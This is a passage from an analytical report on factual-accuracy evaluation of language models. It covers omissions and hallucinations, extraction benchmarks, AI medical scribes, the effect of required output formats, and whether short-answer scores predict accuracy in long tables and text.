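One example printed in the paper raises a further doubt about the recall scores. When asked why English is not the official language of the United States, Llama 3.1 70B replied, correctly at the time, that the country had no official language at the federal level, but it gave no reason. The reply scored 100% on precision and 34% on recall. The average reference list has more than 60 facts, so 34% would be over 20 facts, which are hard to fit into a one-sentence reply. The list may repeat the same fact in different words, or the matching may be generous.

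The paper also presents VeriFact, a method for splitting replies into claims. Annotators found that about 13% of 451 claims extracted by SAFE were incomplete, most often because the splitting had dropped a condition. For example, one reply said the price of gold could fall by 20% to 50% if demand for gold jewellery disappeared, but SAFE's version of the claim left out the condition about demand. VeriFact uses three language models to find such claims and then restores what is missing. In a later test, completing the claims by hand changed the verdict on about a quarter of them, with fewer supported and more contradicted. Omissions by the scorer can therefore make a model look more accurate than it is.

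Jafari and colleagues take their reference facts from retrieved documents instead of other models' replies, and weight each fact by its relevance to the question and its importance to the topic, so a biography loses more for omitting the subject's profession than for omitting a minor award. They conclude that models do substantially better on precision than on recall, but on their LongFact sample, three of the six models had higher recall than precision.

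The biography results from Jafari and colleagues also look wrong. They measured a precision of 13.3% for GPT-4o mini on FActScore's 183 people, whereas Zhao and colleagues measured over 90% for the larger GPT-4o on the same people. In the first test, the retrieved documents neither supported nor contradicted most claims, so the low figure probably reflects insufficient evidence more than false claims.

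### Contextual AI's ExtractBench

Completeness is easier to judge in an extraction task, because a person can list every record in the document. Two unrelated benchmarks from 2026, both named ExtractBench, work this way. One comes from Contextual AI and the other from LlamaIndex.

*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) describes a Contextual AI benchmark of 35 PDF documents of five kinds: credit agreements, company financial reports, research papers, CVs and sports results. Six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, had to return the contents of each document as JSON, a text format that stores data as named fields and lists.

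Only 107 of the 210 replies (51%) were valid JSON that followed the schema. The schema for financial reports has 369 fields, and none of the 42 replies for those reports was valid. But none of the 103 failures was a factual error:

| Reason for failure | Replies |
|---|---|
| The model returned nothing | 41 |
| A comma after the last item in a list or object | 31 |
| The document exceeded Claude's 100-page limit | 20 |
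| The reply broke off | 9 |
| The input was too long for the model | 2 |

JSON doesn't allow a comma after the last item, but a simple program can delete it. Of the 31 replies that failed because of this comma, 20 were for financial reports, nearly half of all the replies for those reports. Nobody knows how many of the values in those 20 replies were right. The page limit is a rule of the provider's service and is unrelated to the model's ability to find facts. An empty reply is a kind of omission, but no user could mistake it for a complete answer.

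In the valid replies, 72.9% of fields passed. Ferguson and colleagues warn that these replies were mostly for the easier documents, so the models might do worse on the others even with perfect formatting.

The benchmark's software distinguishes between fields that have a value, fields set to null and fields that are missing. This lets it separate omissions from invented values, but the main results combine both in one pass rate. Each field in the schema also counts only once per document, even if it applies to hundreds of entries in a list of references, so the pass rate can't show how many records a model left out.

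### LlamaIndex's ExtractBench

*ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026), LlamaIndex's benchmark, does measure missing records. It contains 370 business documents, including fund holdings, invoices, tax forms and bankruptcy filings. The scorer pairs records in the reply with records in the reference to minimize mismatches, then computes precision, recall and F1 over the cells. A single omitted field counts the same as a null. Only missing or extra records can make precision and recall differ, so a large gap between them shows that the system dropped records.

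Short documents here have up to 10 pages and long ones more than 50:

| System | F1, short documents | F1, long documents | Precision, long documents | Recall, long documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87.9 | 27.9 | 83.7 | 26.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 77.4 | 35.8 | 71.2 | 33.7 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 95.7 | 78.9 | 94.0 | 78.6 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 90.1 | 88.1 | 89.4 | 87.5 |
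| Reducto Deep Extract | 94.2 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 92.1 |
| LlamaExtract Agentic Plus | 96.6 | 94.4 | 94.3 | 94.5 |

(Each figure is an average over documents, so the F1 scores don't follow directly from the precision and recall shown.)

Gemini and GPT-5.4 Nano had to produce the whole output in one reply. On long documents, most of what Gemini returned was correct, but it returned only about a quarter of what it should have, despite instructions to include every row. For tables with more than a thousand rows, its F1 was 1.5.

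Most of the recall lost on long documents must come from replies that were accurate but incomplete. Gemini returned nothing usable for 43 of the 370 documents, and each of those scores zero. But its average precision on long documents was 83.7%, so no more than about 16% of them can have scored zero. Facts exhaustion doesn't explain the omissions, because the documents contain the facts. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lost recall to context limits, since most systems can't work through a long document in a single pass and stop early.

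Codex and Claude Code, coding agents that can open the document repeatedly, write programs and check their results, lost far less on long documents. Their instructions recommended writing a script to read large, regular tables, so part of their advantage may be that a program copied the rows instead of the model writing them out.

LlamaExtract Agentic Plus, which ranks first, is LlamaIndex's own product. The company chose the documents and the scoring rules, so its lead over other extraction services needs independent confirmation. The finding about dropped records is more credible because a competitor's product and Claude Code also did well on the long documents. The team has published the data and scoring code, which makes the results easier to check.

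The scoring rules reward guessing for single fields. If the document gives a value, a null scores the same as a wrong answer, so a model that can't read a smudged date loses no points by inventing one. An invented value scores lower than a null only when the field is blank in the document.

### Omissions in medical notes

Some studies of AI scribes, which draft notes from doctor-patient conversations, count omissions separately from false statements. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences. The hallucination rate was 1.47% and the omission rate was 3.45%. The annotators judged that 44% of the hallucinations could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

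The comparison suggests that checking only the written sentences would miss a large part of the problem. It doesn't show that omissions were more than twice as common, because a missing statement isn't one of the sentences in the note, so the two rates may have different denominators.

Omissions aren't always more common than incorrect entries. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe that processed video made 46 errors across 2,160 details from simulated medication histories. Of these, 36 were incorrect entries and 10 were omissions. The details included set items such as the name, strength and dosing directions of each medicine, which may have made omissions less likely, just as a column for area prompts a model to give an area.

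*Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six products for primary care and found deleted words or omissions in the output of all six. The study recorded only whether each fault occurred at least once, so the result gives little indication of how often a scribe omits something important.

### Whether a required format lowers accuracy

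A developer who needs JSON can ask for it in the prompt or enforce it through constrained decoding. In constrained decoding, a program identifies the tokens the format allows at each step, sets the probability of all others to zero and scales up the probabilities of the allowed ones, so the model can't misplace a comma.

Enforcing a schema doesn't ensure that a list is complete. Unless the schema sets a minimum length, the model can close the list after any record and still produce valid JSON. Within a record, enforcement can turn an omission into a hallucination. If the schema requires a numeric area and doesn't allow null, the model has to write a number even if it hasn't learned the correct one.

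When Ferguson and colleagues repeated Contextual AI's test with the providers' features for enforcing a schema, valid replies fell from 107 (51%) to 77 (37%). Most of the drop came from CVs, where valid replies fell from 26 to none because all the providers' systems rejected the schema, not because of how the models wrote.

Enforcing the schema often helped when the systems accepted it. On research papers, GPT-5.2's pass rate rose from 6.2% to 51.0% and GPT-5's from zero to 32.3%. On credit agreements, however, GPT-5's pass rate fell from 86.9% to 70.0%. Ferguson and colleagues suggest that following the format competes with attention to the document. But an invalid reply counts as a failure on all 13 fields, so two invalid replies out of ten would be enough to explain the fall.

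#### Asking for a format and enforcing it

Independent studies mostly use reasoning problems, and they disagree about whether asking for a format or enforcing it is what lowers accuracy. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested six open models on mathematics, science and logic. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Three recent closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, showed no average loss when the prompt only asked for a format.

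*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. Asking for JSON changed scores by between +5.7 and −3.4 points, while enforcing it lowered them by 1.2 points for Qwen3 8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. With only three models and such a wide range, the average effect means little, and developers would have to test the model they plan to use.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that enforcement does no harm if the prompt and the expected format stay the same. Their proof is short. Let y be the correct answer in the required format, and let Z_t be the total probability of the allowed tokens at step t on the way to y. Enforcement divides the probability of each token by Z_t, so

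P_enforced(y) = P(y) / (Z_1 × Z_2 × … × Z_T)

Z_t is never greater than 1, so the probability of the correct answer cannot fall. The paper's test results on open models are consistent with this.

The proof assumes that the model finishes reasoning before the format applies, and that a correct answer in the wrong format counts as wrong. Without the second assumption, enforcing the format can lower accuracy. Suppose a model gives a correct, well-formed answer 60% of the time, a wrong, well-formed answer 20% of the time, and a malformed answer 20% of the time. If enforcement blocks the malformed answers at a single step, accuracy rises from 60% to 60/80, or 75%. But if the malformed answers all contained the right result and the scorer accepted them, accuracy without enforcement would be 80%.

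Lee and colleagues try to recover answers from malformed replies, which may explain some of the disagreement. The stricter comparison is the relevant one for a company whose software rejects any malformed file.

The condition about reasoning probably matters more. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested small models with a schema that had room only for the answer. Enforcing the schema raised the share of valid replies from 61.5% to 100% but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. The share of replies that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%, and software is least likely to catch errors of this kind.

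Stronger models usually handle a required format better. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 did equally well with and without JSON on one task, but Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. The paper's explanation is that a format reduces accuracy mainly when the task is already close to the limit of what the model can do.

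#### Formats for records

Copying a date from an invoice takes much less reasoning than solving a competition problem, so these results may overstate the harm to tables. The evidence on records is thin and mixed. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), models wrote records such as orders and invoices. Enforcing the format raised one weak model from 0% to 75% but lowered the much larger Hermes 4 405B from 92.5% to 35.0% on the first attempt. For user records, the average across all models fell only slightly, from 94.8% to 92.9%.

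Output can follow the required format and still contain wrong values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extraction from supplied text. Most models followed the schema more than 95% of the time, but the highest share of correct values from any model was 83.0% for ordinary text and 23.7% for meeting transcripts.

The transcript figure partly reflects the scorer's strict rule of comparing list items by position. A model that leaves out the first of ten speakers and gets the other nine right can score zero for the whole list. LlamaIndex's scorer would count the same omission as one missing record.

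### Working in several passes

Lee and colleagues recovered most of the accuracy lost to a required format by having models answer freely first and then convert the answer in a second request, so that they didn't have to solve the problem and format the answer at the same time. With a long table, the model can lose more rows in the second request, but a program can easily count the rows before and after.

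The coding agents' results suggest that several passes also reduce the number of records missed in supplied documents. Zhang and colleagues made a more direct comparison with GPT-5.5, which had an F1 of 88.7 over all 370 documents in a single call and 93.6 as part of Codex. The cost rose from about 7 to 28 cents per page. On long documents, Codex still missed about a fifth of the content, so access to tools doesn't guarantee that an agent will go through every page.

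The remaining problems in extraction are mainly checking and cost. A program can process a document page by page, count the rows on each page and compare the sum with any total printed in the document. It also has to remove duplicates where a record continues from one page to the next.

In a search task, completeness is harder to check because nobody has told the agent how many records exist. A system like SearchOS, which keeps a map of unfilled cells for WideSearch tasks, can detect that a known concert has no venue, but not that its searches missed a concert entirely.

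Making several passes helps least when a model works from memory, because no document shows what is still missing. RelationalFactQA prompted each model for more rows until it had none to add, yet some of GPT-4.1's answers still lacked rows. Repeated requests for more rows may also push the model into guessing. Listing the names first and filling in the other columns afterwards would probably help, since GPT-4 found more of the key entries in Berkovitch and colleagues' test when it listed only those.

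The model could at least include a warning that its list may be incomplete. The reader of the county table needed such a warning, but neither F1@K nor cell F1 gives credit for one.

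## Whether short-answer scores predict accuracy in long output

A benchmark that misses omissions and misplaced values may still rank models correctly. Someone choosing a model to build tables mainly needs to know which one will make the fewest mistakes, and short-answer scores could be enough to choose by if the models that score highest also write the most accurate tables.

Under the ordinary-error explanation, short-answer scores should predict accuracy in long output, because multiplying cell accuracies across a row doesn't change which of two models ranks higher. The ranking can change if the models also differ in ways that single questions don't measure, such as how soon they stop adding rows.

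### The case for short questions

Short answers are much easier to grade than long ones. Wei and colleagues read 300 of the automatic grader's verdicts on SimpleQA and disagreed with only two. Automatic scorers of long text are less reliable. Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *FaStfact*, had annotators check the claims in 400 long replies and compared the result with five automatic scorers, all using a variant of F1@K:

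| Scorer | Score for the same replies | Average tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.792 | |
| FaStfact | 0.780 | 5,615 |
| VeriScore | 0.899 | 22,848 |
| ExpertQA, adapted from FActScore | 0.919 | 7,893 |
| SAFE | 0.960 | 49,622 |
| FacTool | 0.987 | 4,480 |

SAFE and FacTool give these replies almost perfect scores, which makes it hard to tell a good model from a better one. FaStfact, the team's own scorer, came closest to the annotators' scores, partly because its errors cancelled out. It scored biographies too high (0.677, against the annotators' 0.522) and replies to another set of prompts, HelloBench, too low (0.774, against 0.889).

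Annotators for *FACTORY* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), a set of difficult prompts for long answers, spent about 12 minutes checking each sentence by hand. At that rate, checking 100 sentences from one model takes 20 hours. If each sentence counted as one claim, a score of 60% would still have a margin of error of about 10 points. With SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, the margin is about 1.5 points, so SimpleQA can distinguish models whose scores are too close for a small hand-checked sample to separate.

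Short questions also test every model on the same facts, whereas a biography's score depends partly on which facts the model includes. Short answers are easy to grade, but Wei and colleagues leave open whether scores on them predict accuracy in long answers.

### Tests in use in late 2026

Developers and independent testers still rely heavily on short questions. AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, is a closed-book benchmark covering 41 topics. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, uses the benchmark's public questions to measure factual accuracy. The model's net score, the share of correct answers minus the share of incorrect ones, was 0.57. It declined fewer questions than Mythos 5 and gave more right and more wrong answers, and its net score was slightly lower, though within the margin of error.

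Artificial Analysis (2026) gives AA-Omniscience 15% of the total weight in the October version of its Intelligence Index, a general ranking of models. Accuracy makes up 10% of the total weight, and avoiding hallucinations makes up 5%.

SimpleQA is still used in a cleaner version, *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), which removed duplicates and wrong labels, balanced the topics and kept 1,000 questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best F1 at the time, 55.6. In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview answered 70.2% of the questions correctly, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results. F1 here can't be lower than the percentage of questions answered correctly, so the best score rose by at least 14.6 points in well under a year.

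OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test that is closer to ordinary use. OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error and had Astra answer instead. Astra made errors in a substantially smaller share of its replies than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it repeated the flagged error significantly less often. OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually prone to hallucination, so the error rates are much higher than in normal use.

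Like whole-table success, the any-error score counts a reply as a failure if it contains a single mistake, so a model could improve its score by writing less. The system card reports health scores adjusted for reply length but mentions no such adjustment for hallucinations.

The selection may also favour Astra. The flagged errors came from earlier models, and if GPT-5.6 Sol was among them, the test includes cases that Sol is known to have got wrong. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), complain that the card doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

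Some current tests involve long or structured output, but they supply the facts in the prompt. *Thomson* (2026), a developer's report on the continual training of frontier models, uses one such test, FACTS Grounding, alongside SimpleQA Verified. FACTS Grounding has 860 prompts that call for long answers based on supplied text of up to 32,000 tokens, and three language models judge whether the answers stick to that text.

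Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced AA-Paperclip in November for its Decision Index, which covers models that make decisions and extract facts. The test contains 1,500 CVs, receipts, invoices and research papers. Models give 15 answers about each document, and all 15 must be right for the document to count as correct. If errors were independent, a model with 95% accuracy per answer would pass only 46% of the documents. AA-Paperclip makes up 30% of the index, twice as much as the short-answer knowledge test adapted from AA-Omniscience. Since the same models take both tests, comparing their ranks would help show whether short-answer scores predict accuracy in long output.

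| Test | Where the facts come from | Output | What one error does |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience | Memory | Short answer | Fails one question |
| SimpleQA Verified | Memory | Short answer | Fails one question |
| OpenAI's flagged conversations | Not specified | Whole chat reply | Fails the reply |
| FACTS Grounding | Supplied text | Long prose | Can fail the reply, if the judges notice |
| AA-Paperclip | Supplied document | 15 answers | Fails the document |

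None of these tests has a model write a table from memory.

#### Several rankings from one test

Even on short questions, a model's rank depends on how the score treats declined answers. Applying AA-Omniscience's net score to the original SimpleQA results shows how much this can matter:

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Declined | Correct minus incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | −5.4 |
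| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | −22.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | −7.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% | −14.5 |

Claude 3 Haiku has a higher net score than GPT-4o, although it answered only about one question in twenty correctly. When filling in a table, Haiku would leave almost every cell empty, while GPT-4o would enter many wrong values.

Newer models show the same split. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a June 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, Claude Fable 5 ranked first on AA-Omniscience for accuracy but 15th for its non-hallucination rate. That rate falls when a model answers wrongly instead of declining to answer. Accuracy is probably the better guide if a table needs a value in every cell, but the non-hallucination rate matters more if the user would rather have a blank than an error.

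### The same systems on short and long tasks

Few published studies score the same models on both short answers and long or structured output, and most of those were studying something else. SLAQ, by ul Islam and colleagues, comes closest to a direct comparison. Most of the models it tested did about equally well in both formats, so it seems uncommon for a model to do well in one and very badly in the other. But these models were small and had similar scores, so even a small loss of accuracy in long answers could change their ranking if some models lost more than others.

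Model rankings can also change for reasons unrelated to knowledge. On OneWordQA, Li and colleagues' set of simple questions, a small Llama model overtook another model when each prompt contained six questions instead of one, mainly because the other model often ignored the required format.

LlamaIndex's ExtractBench allows a similar comparison for extraction. It doesn't include single questions, but it does show whether systems that do well on short documents also do well on long ones. These are the ranks of six systems by cell F1:

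| System | Rank on short documents | Rank on long documents |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaExtract Agentic Plus | 1 | 1 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Reducto Deep Extract | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 4 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6 | 5 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if the order is the same, −1 if it is reversed and around 0 if the two are unrelated. With *n* systems and a difference in rank of *d* for each,

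ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 8) / (6 × 35) = 0.77

This is fairly good agreement, but with only six systems, random rankings would agree at least this well about 5% of the time. Most of the agreement comes from the gap between the two models that had to answer in a single reply and the other four systems, and among those four the correlation is only 0.4.

Rankings therefore seem to carry over to long output better between systems that are far apart than between close competitors. Two models can also look equal on an easy measure but differ greatly on a stricter one, as Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in Topaz and colleagues' study of references. Accuracy at the start of an answer can also be misleading. In Chakrabarti's study, Qwen3 32B started its biographies more accurately than the 14B model but was less accurate on average.

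A model's long-form score on one set of questions may also be a poor guide to its long answers on another. *MAD-Fact* (2025) tested models on LongFact, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked only eighth for recall and QwQ-32B ranked ninth for precision. On Chinese questions, QwQ-32B was among the top three for overall factuality.

### How much the choice of questions matters

FACTORY provides the clearest evidence that the questions asked can affect accuracy as much as the length of the output. Chen and colleagues tested six models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, on the FACTORY prompts and two earlier prompt sets. The test was open-book, with 20 retrieved passages supplied with each prompt. Annotators checked the claims in 100 sentences from each model on each prompt set.

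| Prompts | Share of claims with support |
|---|---|
| LongFact | Over 90% for most models |
| FactBench, hard prompts | About 85% |
| FACTORY, all prompts | About 75% |
| FACTORY, hard prompts | About 60% |

The replies were about equally long in every set, so length doesn't explain the 30-point difference. When Zhao and colleagues lengthened biographies from 100 to 500 words, precision fell by only four points, though the two studies used different models and methods.

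The abstract's figure of about 40% non-factual claims comes from the hard prompts and partly reflects how the team chose them. The team first discarded prompts on which Llama models had a precision of 60% or more. People then edited or rejected faulty prompts, which left 10,156. For the 421 hard prompts, the team selected ones on which some of the Claude and GPT models they were testing had a precision of around 50%. This almost guaranteed a high error rate for those models, so their error rate on the hard prompts doesn't estimate how often they are wrong in ordinary use.

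This kind of selection can also distort rankings. If a model's failures decide which questions stay in a test, that model will tend to score lower than an equally good model that wasn't used in the selection. SimpleQA has this problem because its writers could keep a question only if at least one OpenAI model got it wrong. Wei and colleagues checked that the questions were also hard for Claude models, but not that they were as hard for Claude models as for OpenAI's.

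Faulty questions can also affect scores. One LongFact prompt is about the role of the United States in the Treaty of Tordesillas, which was signed in 1494, almost three centuries before the country existed. Chen and colleagues also found that 16% of FactBench's hard prompts contain words such as "best" or "top", which call for opinions that a checker can't easily confirm. SimpleQA avoids most such problems because each question must have one indisputable answer.

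To find out why FACTORY is hard, Chen and colleagues took 100 of the hard prompts and replaced each with about two general questions about the people, places or things it named. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered both versions without retrieved passages. Their precision was higher on the general questions but still low compared with earlier benchmarks. The team concludes that the original prompts require both obscure knowledge and reasoning across facts. The low scores on the general questions suggest missing knowledge. But general questions can also be answered with easier facts, so the improvement isn't good evidence that the models have trouble combining facts.

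A short test on county areas may predict the accuracy of a table of county areas better than a long-form test on unrelated subjects. General short-answer scores are a rougher guide. In SimpleQA, for example, about a third of the answers are dates and a quarter are people, while only 15% are numbers, which the table needs.

### Different hallucination rates and different rankings

Hallucination rates also vary greatly between tasks. Huang and Lane (2026), in *SHAM-Bench*, combined 6,461 texts from six existing datasets in which people had marked the hallucinated words:

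| Task | Average share of words marked as hallucinated |
|---|---|
| Describing structured data in prose | 4.0% |
| Answering questions from a supplied passage | 4.1% |
| Translation | 13.6% |
| Answering questions without a supplied passage | 21.0% |
| Biographies | 22.7% |
| Summaries | 29.4% |

Hallucination rates for summaries range from 3.0% in one dataset to 46.6% in another. The dataset with the highest rate supplies more than half of the summaries, and its summaries come from much older and weaker systems than today's chatbots. Without it, the average for summaries is about 9%, below the rate for translation, so the data don't show that models hallucinate most when they write summaries. Huang and Lane also point out that the datasets have different rules for what annotators should mark.

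Researchers sometimes deliberately raise the hallucination rate in a dataset. For *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) selected questions on which one model's answer shared little wording with the correct one, because they expected more hallucinations there. Their dataset's 35% hallucination rate is therefore not an estimate of how often models hallucinate.

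Even a fair comparison of rates between tasks would say nothing about whether the same models do best on each. In this invented example, the average rate is 4% for questions with a supplied passage and 22.5% for biographies in both cases, but the better biographer changes:

| Model | Questions with a passage | Biographies, case 1 | Biographies, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3% | 20% | 25% |
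| Model B | 5% | 25% | 20% |

Finding out which case is true requires scores for the same models on both tasks. SHAM-Bench doesn't provide them because it ranks hallucination detectors, not the models that wrote the texts.

The detectors' ranks change between tasks. A detector trained on the RAGTruth dataset came first of five at marking hallucinated words in answers based on a supplied passage, but third on biographies. GPT-5 mini, which was only given a prompt, came fourth on the answers and first on biographies. The likely reason is that the answers also came from RAGTruth. Models that write text could change ranks for similar reasons if their developers trained them heavily on short questions or on filling in tables.

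### What each score allows a reader to infer

| Result | What a reader may infer | What a reader may not infer |
|---|---|---|
| High accuracy on short questions | The model can usually recall facts like those in the test when a question names the subject. It is probably a better source of table values than a model that scores far lower. | That it will list every record, put each value in the right row or leave a blank when unsure. A small lead over another model doesn't show that it writes better tables. |
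| High claim-level score on long text | Most of what the model wrote in reply to those prompts has support. | That nothing important is missing, that the claims fit together, or that the model would do as well on harder prompts or with a schema that dictates which facts to give. |
| High row score | The model found most of the expected records and got every cell in them right, for tables of similar width on similar subjects. | That the whole table is correct, that totals and linked tables agree, or that a result from a search or extraction task also holds for tables written from memory. |
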